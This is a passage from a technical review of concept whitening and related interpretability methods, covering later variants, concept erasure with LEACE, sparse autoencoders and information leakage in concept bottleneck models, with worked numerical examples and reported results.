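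Shuffling the age axis barely changed the loss. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, which fits the attention doctors pay to size, but well over a hundred axes mattered more. Duke Today reports that the network appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border" on its own. The evidence is the top ten pictures on axis 76, the unnamed axis that mattered most, but these suggest that the axis responds to borders in general rather than irregular ones.

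### Results from other teams

Other researchers have found a larger drop in accuracy on some tasks. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) compared CW with ordinary ResNets on two collections of skin images, averaging the results over three runs. The AUC here measures how well the models diagnose lesions, not how well they detect concepts.

| Collection | AUC, ResNet | AUC, CW | Accuracy, ResNet | Accuracy, CW |
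|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (827 pictures) | 89.48% | 86.50% | 84.48% | 83.85% |
| SkinCon (3,230 pictures) | 80.85% | 79.49% | 78.85% | 78.28% |

Hou and colleagues point out that CW works best when each concept picture can be cropped to show one thing. A medical picture usually shows several signs of disease at once, and cropping it takes an expert's time. Hou and colleagues had some reason to stress CW's weaknesses because they were proposing a modified version, but CW still had a higher AUC than the six other concept-based methods they tested.

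In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), CW raised accuracy in predicting people's intentions from 73.0% to 84.0%. Leaving out some of the concepts lowered accuracy below that of the model without CW. The choice of concepts can therefore matter far more than it did for scenes.

Aligning the axes can also fail. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used Chen and colleagues' code in a small network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were below 4. They named one axis for the digit 1 and another for the digit 2. In most runs, only one of the two axes reached an AUC above 0.8. In a run where both exceeded 0.9, the final layer's weights were 0.874 for the first axis and 0.056 for the second, although both digits count equally towards the right answer. Each axis in that run also still carried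 information about the other digits. The network had only eight channels, so CW had far fewer axes available than in ResNet18.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, adapted the code for artificial pictures of simple shapes. CW did about as well as the other methods on the main task, but its axes were at least as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels.

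The papers give less evidence about training time. Chen and colleagues report no significant slowdown but give no timings, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give only a total of about 180 GPU-hours for all their experiments. A rough count of multiplications makes Chen and colleagues' claim plausible. For 64 pictures in layer 16 of ResNet18, computing the covariance matrix, taking five Newton steps and applying the result needs about 3.7 billion multiplications. One convolutional layer at that point in the network needs 7.4 billion, and most of the network's 17 convolutional layers need a similar number, so CW adds about 3% to the multiplications in a forward pass.

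Speed in practice also depends on how efficiently the hardware runs these operations. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), which applies CW to crystals, likewise approximates the whitening matrix, because calculating it directly takes a lot of computation and is unstable. CW may also need more memory. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained it on batches of 256 pictures, compared with 32 for the other methods, to better estimate the statistics that whitening requires.

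## Later methods that decorrelate or rotate concept axes

Concept whitening (CW) leaves most of a layer's axes unnamed, and it cannot fully match concepts that are correlated. Several teams have since modified CW to address these problems or apply it to other kinds of data. Other researchers leave the trained network unchanged and adjust only the directions they read from it. Some work on language models also uses whitening, though it did not start from CW.

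### Trees and groups of concepts

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, wanted related concepts to stay close together. They used 9,173 pictures of 21 kinds of agricultural object and a tree in which, for example, "Apple" is the parent of "Apple Fuji" and "Apple Melrose". Pictures of a parent concept should score high on the axes of its children as well as on its own. If mᵢ is the average whitened vector for concept i, and i has Nᵢ children c, the method maximises

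Σᵢ [ qᵢ · mᵢ + (1 / Nᵢ) Σ_c q_c · mᵢ ]

CW pulls a child's axis towards m_c. Here, collecting the terms for one child gives a target of m_c + m_parent / N, where N is the number of children the parent has, so the axis turns partly towards the parent. A further loss pushes pictures of sibling concepts a set distance apart but keeps them closer to each other than to pictures of their "cousins" in the tree.

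With a ResNet50 network, the new method reached 69.49% accuracy and CW reached 69.25%. Results varied by more than three points between runs, so the two methods did equally well. The evidence about the names consists of example pictures. In layer 4, CW's top five pictures for "Apple Melrose" all showed weeds, while the new method's top pictures fitted their names better.

Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, tried to make the unnamed axes easier to interpret. Their team includes Rudin, one of CW's inventors. They give each general concept, such as nape colour in birds, its own set S of axes. Most of these belong to specific concepts, such as "white nape", and at least one is free. Pictures with a specific label work as they do in CW. For pictures with only the general label, the method maximises the average of

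max over j in S of qⱼ · x

where x is a picture's whitened vector. Each picture therefore pulls on whichever axis in the set already responds to it most. In one test, the researchers included birds with blue napes in the general set but gave them no specific label. The top pictures on the free axis shared a nape colouring that no labelled axis covered. Some top pictures on the "green nape" axis, however, showed birds in front of green leaves.

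For 36 bird concepts, the average AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.670 for CW in the same layer of ResNet18. The advantage largely disappeared in deep layers for everyday objects. The size of the gain on birds is uncertain, because the paper also reports an average AUC of 0.616 for what seems to be the same measurement on the same layer and concepts. That figure rises to 0.865 when each axis must distinguish its concept only from others in its group.

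Both methods group concepts, but neither uses the blocks of correlated axes that Chen and colleagues suggested. All axes must still be uncorrelated, even those for two kinds of apple, so the limitation for correlated concepts remains.

Hou and colleagues kept CW's objective but changed its input, because a picture of a skin lesion often shows several concepts (signs of disease) at once. They first train a classifier on labels for whole pictures, then use it to make a mask of the region that most supports each concept. Only whitened vectors from that region count towards the concept's average. On Derm7pt, the AUC for diagnosis rose from 86.96% without masks to 88.60% with them, and the AUC for detecting concepts rose from 74.79% to 77.40%. Random masks gave 87.78% and 75.93%, so about half of the improvement may not come from finding the right region. The masks can also repeat the classifier's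 mistakes, such as marking metal instead of wheels.

### Molecules and crystals

*Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) applies CW to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer updates an atom's list of numbers using the lists of neighbouring atoms. CW can then use the same whitening and objective for atoms as it does for positions in a picture.

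The concept examples come from calculated properties, so nobody has to label them. One concept for predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain is having fewer than five nitrogen and oxygen atoms in total. The researchers compared five ways of combining the atoms' values into the single score used to align the axes. The table gives the AUC for predicting each property, averaged over 15 runs, for one type of graph network and a simpler network that does not use the graph.

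| Property | Graph network | With CW, worst to best of five | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes into the brain | 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | 0.86 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Failed trials for toxicity | 0.84 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Blocks HIV | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.84 |

Proietti and colleagues emphasise the best of the five, which makes CW look better than a user choosing in advance could expect. They also trained for up to 50 more epochs after adding CW, because one epoch, which was enough for images, gave very poor results here.

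The gain in interpretability is less clear. The researchers removed the parts of each molecule that an explanation tool marked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell. For passage into the brain, the average fall was 0.31 with CW and 0.24 without it, but the standard deviations were about 0.4. The concept names can also mislead. A high value on the axis called "# Heteroatoms" (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) should mean few heteroatoms, because the axis was aligned with molecules that have fewer than six. This concept also overlaps heavily with the one for nitrogen and oxygen, which are themselves heteroatoms, yet CW requires the two axes to be uncorrelated.

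*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* extends CW to concepts that have a numerical value, such as the angle between three atoms. On 33,520 simulated crystals, the network classified the stacking of layers with 84.94% accuracy, compared with 85.58% with batch normalisation. In a second network, which predicted magnetic order, R² (the share of a property's variation that an axis accounts for) was about 0.6 for electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the strength of magnetic coupling. However, the paper's R² measures how well any axis tracks the property, so a high value does not show that the axis named after that property tracks it.

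### Rotating a trained network without concept labels

Bau and colleagues had found that a random rotation makes a layer's axes harder to name. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, looked for a rotation that makes them easier to name, using only the layer's values on unlabelled pictures. They start from the fact that some concepts exclude each other. One patch of a picture may show a car, a plane or the sky, but usually only one of them. If each axis detected a concept, most axes would therefore answer "no" for any given patch. The method looks for perpendicular directions wᵢ and thresholds bᵢ such that

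wᵢ · x > bᵢ

holds for only a few directions i at each position x.

The earlier example with a lamp unit and a bed unit shows why this can work. A lamp has the values (2, 0) and a bed has (0, 2), so with a threshold of 1, each object gets one "yes". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the bed a value of 1.41 on both axes, and therefore two "yes" answers, so the method would select the original axes.

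The names then have to come from a person or a labelled dataset such as Broden. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the new axes scored better than the original ones on interpretability measures adapted from Network Dissection, across several networks and training sets.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, used an older criterion called varimax. It chooses the rotation that makes the squared values on each axis vary as much as possible, which pushes each value towards either zero or a large number. For the lamp and the bed, the squared values on the original lamp axis are 4 and 0, with a variance of 4, but after the turn they are 2 and 2, with a variance of 0. Rotation cannot help if the data form a round, bell-shaped cloud, which looks the same along every axis, so the paper includes a statistical test for structure that depends on the rotation.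 On a collection of pictures with misleading backgrounds, removing the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 22.6%.

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the data, then rotates it to make the axes as independent as possible. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports that axes from an image network matched axes from a set of word vectors fairly well. This match would be surprising if the axes were only accidents of one network's training.

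### Keeping concept vectors at right angles

TCAV trains each concept vector separately, so vectors for correlated concepts can point in partly the same direction. Suppose the vector for "wheel" is (1, 0) and the vector for "metal" is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting one unit of "wheel" from a layer's values also lowers the "metal" score by 0.6. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari and colleagues (2025) therefore use the usual labelled pictures to train concept vectors for a finished network, but add a penalty when the vectors are not at right angles to each other. The objective also requires each vector to keep pointing in the direction of its concept. These two aims conflict if wheels and metal move the layer's values in similar directions.

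The researchers tested the method on concepts with artificial and natural correlations. They found that they could add or remove a concept without affecting the concepts correlated with it.

Scores along perpendicular vectors can be correlated unless the data are white. In the elongated cloud used to explain CW, the original axes are perpendicular, but the values along them have a correlation of 0.8. Allowing this correlation is an advantage over CW when the concepts themselves are correlated. The scores for wheels and metal can rise and fall together, as they do in street scenes, while a step along one vector still leaves the other score unchanged.

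### Whitening the output vectors of a language model

A language model computes a vector λ(x) from the text so far and compares it with an output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The larger λ(x) · γ(y) is, the more probable the word. A concept such as "male or female" may correspond to a direction between output vectors, for instance from "king" to "queen". But the model's predictions do not determine the angles between such directions. For any invertible matrix A, let

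g(y) = A γ(y) and ℓ(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ λ(x)

Then ℓ(x) · g(y) = λ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ A γ(y) = λ(x) · γ(y), so every prediction stays the same while the angles change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this freedom and adds that subtracting a constant vector from every γ(y) also leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the claim that concepts lie along directions as a family of claims that differ in which representations are considered the same.

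Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), choose A so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, gender and language can vary independently because a writer can replace "king" with "queen" without switching from English to French. They call the resulting way of measuring angles the causal inner product. They also assume that the values of such concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary.

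Whitening follows from these assumptions if there are enough concepts to fill the space. Turn the new space so that each concept lies on one axis. The value of concept k for word y is then coordinate k of g(y). Independent values have a covariance of zero, so

A Cov(γ) Aᵀ = D

where D has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The assumptions do not fix the scale of each axis. Setting every variance to 1 makes D the identity matrix, which gives

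AᵀA = Cov(γ)⁻¹

After centring, the inner product of two word vectors in the transformed space is γ(y)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ(y′). The transformation therefore meets the same condition that defines the whitening matrix in concept whitening (CW).

According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, the causal inner product gives the same geometry for reading a concept and steering a model with it. Whitening gives CW the same advantage. The independence assumption is strong, though, because concepts that can vary independently may still be correlated across a vocabulary, as wheels and metal were in the street scenes.

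Experiments give mixed support for whitening in language models. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that in all 17 models tested, concept directions tended to avoid the dominant directions of the output vectors. Whitening enlarges the weaker directions, so it could make such concepts easier to find. But in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), whitening text embeddings lowered classification accuracy for every model and dataset, by as much as 11 points. A linear classifier could in principle undo the whitening, so the information was probably still there. But whitening may have enlarged noise as well, making it harder to learn from limited data.

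### Erasing a concept with whitening

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by removing it from a layer. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", changes the layer's values as little as possible, in average squared distance, while making their covariance with the concept zero. No linear classifier trained on the result can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the picture. For centred values x, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula in a form equivalent to

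x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) x

LEACE whitens the values, uses the projection P to pick out the part along the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. For a concept that is either present or absent, P projects onto at most one direction.

In the example used for CW, the covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]], horses are centred on (2, 1) and boats on (1, 2). Whitening moves horses to (1, 0), so LEACE removes the first whitened value:

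x′ = x − ((2x₁ − x₂) / 3) · (2, 1)

The horse average becomes (0, 0), and the boat average stays at (1, 2). Removing everything along (2, 1) without whitening would also erase the horse concept, but it would move the boat average to (−0.6, 1.2). The average squared change over all pictures is 5 with LEACE and 8.2 with this simpler method.

If the concept's label Z is known for every item, the correction can be even smaller. *LEACE* (2023) shows that the best method then subtracts only the part of x that can be predicted from Z, which shifts the two groups until their averages are equal.

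*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE amounts to removing a single direction when the data are already white. Setting a named axis to zero in a CW layer therefore prevents linear classifiers at that layer from detecting the concept, provided that the axis points exactly along the concept's average.

Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, apply a similar method to language models. They whiten the values in a finished model's last layer, rotate them so that some axes align with harmful answers, set those axes to zero, then undo the rotation and the whitening. In a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, the share of test cases in which the harmful answer was more probable than the harmless one fell from 77.9% to 44.7%. In the instruction-trained version, the same setting raised that share from 22.4% to 25.4%.

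Erasure of this kind does not guarantee an AUC of 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank items by a concept even when items with and without the concept have the same average score. Suppose four pictures with stripes score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and pictures without stripes all score 0. Both averages are 0, but a striped picture scores higher than an unstriped one three times out of four, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

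### More concepts than axes

A layer with d axes can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with 512 axes cannot give each of the 1,197 concepts in Broden a direction perpendicular to all the others. If networks represent more features than they have axes, as many researchers suspect, some of the features' directions cannot be perpendicular to each other.

Small overlaps between concept directions need not cause much interference. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.044, in size. Suppose every concept has a random direction and a picture shows ten concepts, each with strength 1. The measured strength of any one concept then includes interference of about √10 × 0.044 = 0.14 from the others. With 500 concepts in the picture, the interference would be about as large as the signal. A network can therefore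 store many more concepts than it has axes if only a few of them occur at once.

This objection still allows seven named axes in a CW layer, but it suggests that the other 505 may each respond to a mixture of concepts, in which case no rotation could give every concept its own axis. One compromise is to require right angles only between groups of features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a rotation without labels and splits the new axes into groups that are as independent as possible. In a toy model, the method assigned a group of 20 features to a subspace with only six axes.

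Sparse autoencoders drop the requirement of right angles altogether. For a layer's values z, a sparse autoencoder computes

aₖ = max( 0, eₖ · z + cₖ ) and ẑ = b + Σ aₖ dₖ

where the directions dₖ, usually of length 1, can far outnumber the layer's axes. In a common version, training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aₖ

The first term favors an accurate reconstruction of z, and the second keeps most of the numbers aₖ at zero. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, people or another model name each feature by looking at the inputs with the highest values of aₖ. CW instead fits a direction to a concept named in advance, so it always returns an axis for that concept, even if the match is poor. A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the concept, or may split it among several.

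In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared supervised directions with sparse-autoencoder features on language models. Supervised directions, including the simple difference between averages, detected concepts better than features chosen by their existing descriptions. Choosing the features with labelled examples greatly improved detection, so part of the problem was matching features to names. Fraser and Wielopolski avoid this search in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They fix the positions of a few chosen concepts during training, using labels for less than 0.1% of the data, and let the network learn the rest.

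## Concept bottleneck models and the information they leak

In a network with concept whitening (CW), the later layers can use unnamed axes to compute the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues prevented this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which appeared the same year as CW. They built networks in which every axis of one layer has a name and the later layers receive only the values on those axes. Direct attribute prediction (DAP) had already computed attributes first and then the class from the attributes alone, but it used separately trained classifiers and hand-designed features. Koh and colleagues put both steps into one deep network.

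### From picture to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor g turns a picture x into a list of k numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each named concept. The label predictor f computes the answer from that list:

ŷ = f(g(x))

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues took a standard network, resized one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and added a training loss that encourages each unit to match its concept. Every training picture therefore needs a value for every concept as well as a task label. For its concepts, concept whitening (CW) needs only a separate set of example pictures for each one.

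Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict the true concepts from pictures, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only after training.
- Sequential: g learns as before and then stays fixed, while f learns from the values that g predicts.
- Joint: g and f learn together, and the program minimises

Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

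Here L_Y measures the error in the label of picture i, L_C measures the error in its concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units are not trained to match their names. As λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training.

With independent training, f learns only from correct concept values, so it cannot learn to use anything else that the predicted values contain. With sequential training, f learns from the predicted values, so it can use that extra information. With joint training, the error in predicting the label also changes g, so training can adjust the concept values to make the label easier to predict.

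### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray task was to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the concepts were ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The table gives error rates for the birds and root mean square errors for the knees, with the knee concepts rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

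| Model | Birds, species | Birds, concepts | Knees, severity | Knees, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The standard network has no concept units, so the researchers measured its concept errors with linear probes fitted after training. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the independent model's was 6.5 points higher.

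The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the training images of each bird species onto one kind of background, such as forest paths, and changed the pairings for the test. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against varied backgrounds in training, which made the background a poorer clue to wing colour than to species.

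The low concept errors on birds are weaker evidence than they appear that the network detects the named concepts. Each photograph had labels from only one crowdworker, and crowdworkers often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. A network could therefore recognise the species and infer the wing colour from it, and testing it against these labels would not show whether it had done this or detected the colour directly. Lampert and colleagues had the same problem because they counted every tiger as an example of "paws".

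### Correcting concepts by hand

Since the label depends only on the concept values, a user can correct one of them and get a new prediction. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can lower the bone spur value and see whether the predicted severity falls. Correcting one value in a concept whitening layer would leave the other 511 axes unchanged, and some of them could still carry information about the concept.

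Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted values with the true ones from the dataset. On knees, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. It chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. Unlike a real expert, the simulated one also never made a mistake.

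Interventions helped the independent models most, because their label predictors had learned from true values. The sequential and joint bird models use unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious score to enter for "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but its error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

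Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with λ = 0.01, which gave the concept loss little weight. Replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. The label predictor must have relied on something in the predicted values that the true concepts did not contain.

### A wing score that reveals the species

Researchers call such extra information leakage. Suppose a model has to tell ravens from crows, and its only concept is "black wing". Both species have black wings, so the true concept value is "yes" for every picture and can't distinguish the species. But the concept predictor gives ravens a score of 0.97 and crows 0.91. A person would read both scores as a confident "yes", while the label predictor can put a threshold at 0.94 and identify every bird correctly.

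Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If ravens and crows are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, the same as for a coin toss. The true concept removes none of it and the score removes all of it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define task leakage as

I(ĉ; y | c)

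This is the information that the predicted concepts give about the label y when the true concepts c are already known. In the example it is 1 bit.

Leakage can also occur between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines inter-concept leakage by the condition

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

The value for concept i then contains more information about concept j than the true value of concept i does. Ravens have wedge-shaped tails and crows have fan-shaped ones, so the wing score in the example also indicates tail shape. The right-hand side accounts for real correlations, so a "wheel" value isn't leaky if it predicts metal only as well as the true presence of wheels does.

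A detection test does not reveal this leakage. If all birds with pale wings score below 0.5, the "black wing" axis has an AUC of 1. An intervention would expose the leakage. If a user confirms that a crow has a black wing by setting the score to 1, the model's correct answer changes to "raven".

Joint training rewards this arrangement. Suppose each loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If both species scored 0.97, the average concept loss would be 0.030. Lowering the score for crows to 0.91 raises that average to 0.062, but the label loss can then fall from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, almost to zero. This reduces the joint loss for any λ below about 22, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds.

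The label predictor can also compare two scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. If "fur" scores slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, the order of the two scores identifies the animal.

### One concept that does the work of ten

If the concept values carried information only about their concepts, a model with a single concept should do much worse than one with all ten. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained a separate model for each concept and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table shows the error in predicting severity for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

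| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 8 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model with only concept 10 was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten concepts, though the true value of concept 10 predicts severity poorly. The model's single number for concept 10 must therefore have carried a good deal of other information about severity. The independent models were about as accurate as predictions from the true concept values, as expected if f learns to use only those values. For most concepts, the sequential models were somewhat more accurate than predictions from the true values, which suggests a smaller leak than in the joint models.

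The true values of all ten concepts predict severity far better than any model does. The concepts therefore describe severity well, and most of the models' remaining error comes from predicting the concepts.

Leakage also distorts explanations of how much each concept matters. On the bird images, Margeloiu and colleagues compared each concept's importance in the sequential and joint models with its importance in a predictor that received the true concept values. The R² between the scores was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

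### Predicting odd numbers from absent fours and fives

Joint training gives the concept predictor a reason to include information about the label, but leakage also occurs in sequential training, which removes that reason. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every picture of a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A label predictor that received the true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time, but the sequential model was right 69% of the time.

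The concept predictor was never trained on odd-or-even labels. But its score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and different digits lie at different distances. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between this score and a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures vary most. That position is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The label predictor only had to learn to use the part of this information that remained in the two scores.

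Concepts can leak information even when they have no meaning. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side each picture fell on as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true values | Accuracy from predicted scores |
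|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The difference between the last two columns reflects leakage. The 78.3% comes from the true values, so it is not leakage under the definitions above. Still, a model can predict its labels fairly well from the answers to a hundred meaningless yes-or-no questions, so good accuracy does not show that its concepts are relevant to the task.

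The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. On an artificial task, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Predicted concepts reached 95.9% when the concept units were unbounded and 89.5% when a function limited them to values between 0 and 1.

### When a concept is missing

Leakage helps a model most when its concepts leave out something the label depends on. To study this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers for each example and defined three concepts, each true if the corresponding number is positive. The label is "yes" if at least two of the three numbers are positive. They then trained a joint model with concept labels for only the first two concepts.

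Without leakage, a predictor can reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, because the two known concepts settle the label only in the half of cases where they agree. In the other half, the label depends entirely on the third concept, so the predictor has to guess. The joint model had an accuracy above 90% and an AUC of 0.999, so its two named units must have carried information about the third concept as well. Each unit alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

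Labeling all three concepts reduced leakage between them but did not remove it. Each unit still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the concepts were independent and the AUCs should have been near 0.5.

CW and some bottleneck models have unnamed axes, which could hold information about missing concepts and so keep it out of the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by adding one unnamed unit. The named units still leaked information about the missing concept, predicting it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The unnamed unit predicted it with an average AUC of 0.4, which varied by 0.4 between runs, and they conclude that it did not reliably match the missing concept. However, an unnamed unit may fall rather than rise when a concept is present, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that the unit often did track the missing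 concept, in one direction or the other.

### Where concept predictors look

A model can also predict a concept from parts of the image that the concept doesn't describe. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the concepts in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird instead of the wing, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. Three saliency methods gave similar results, and the independent model did no better than the joint one.

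Independent training prevents the label predictor from exploiting extra information, but it does not make the concept predictor use the part of the image that the concept describes. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this collection, so the predictor can often infer leg colour as well from the head as from the leg. Farhadi and colleagues had found the same kind of substitution with wheels and metal.

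The saliency maps are suggestive at best, because Margeloiu and colleagues show only example pictures and say that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. A more direct test would be to change the colour of the legs in a photograph and check whether the "leg colour" score changes accordingly.

### Uncorrelated axes that still share information

Mahinpei and colleagues found inter-concept leakage in the small digit network described earlier, even though CW removes the correlations between axes. They used the run in which both named axes detected their digits well, and confirmed that whitening had reduced the correlations. They then trained a separate network to detect the digits 1, 2 and 3 from the full feature map of a single axis. Whichever axis it received, named or unnamed, it detected each digit with more than 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would give about 83%,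 since each digit made up roughly a sixth of the pictures.

One reason is that an AUC uses a single number per axis, while the feature map holds a value for every position. A map on which 1s generally score high can still show the outline of a 2. The layers after CW in this network could not use most of that information, because they reduce each map to one number before the final weighted sum. But in a deep network with CW in a middle layer, the later layers receive the whole maps.

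The other reason would apply even if each axis had only one value. Zero correlation does not rule out non-linear dependence, as the early example of an axis with the values −1, 0 and 1 showed, and two whitened axes can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the value A on a "horse" axis is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the value on a "boat" axis is

B = A² − 2/3

The covariance of A and B, the average of A³ − 2A/3, is zero, so whitening would only rescale the two axes. Yet A determines B, and they share 0.92 bits of information. A later layer with a non-linear function can easily compute B from A. Zero correlation would imply independence if the values followed a joint normal distribution, but CW does not ensure that they do.

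CW training also allows information about the label to leak into the concept axes. The layers below the CW layer learn only from classification errors, so nothing penalises them for putting information about the scene on the "airplane" axis.

### Impurity scores

To compare methods, researchers need a number that covers all pairs of axes and concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed one in their 2023 paper on metrics for concept representations, the oracle impurity score. For each axis i and concept j, they train a small network to predict the concept from that axis alone and record its AUC, Aᵢⱼ. They repeat this with the true value of concept i in place of the axis, which gives Bᵢⱼ. For k concepts, the score is

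(2 / k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)² )

It is 0 if every axis predicts every concept exactly as well as the true values do, and 1 if every AUC is off by 0.5. Real correlations between concepts do not worsen a model's score, since they raise both A and B.

In the three-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, the concepts were independent, so B is 1 when i and j are the same and 0.5 otherwise. Each unit detected its own concept almost perfectly and the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. With these values, the formula gives a score of about 0.25.

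Information about a concept can also be spread over several axes, each of which reveals almost nothing alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added a niche impurity score, which measures how well a network can predict a concept from all the axes that are not closely associated with it.

They found that CW's axes were at least as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels, which fits the example with A and B. Whitening leaves non-linear dependence in place, and the small networks can detect it.

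### Measuring leakage in bits

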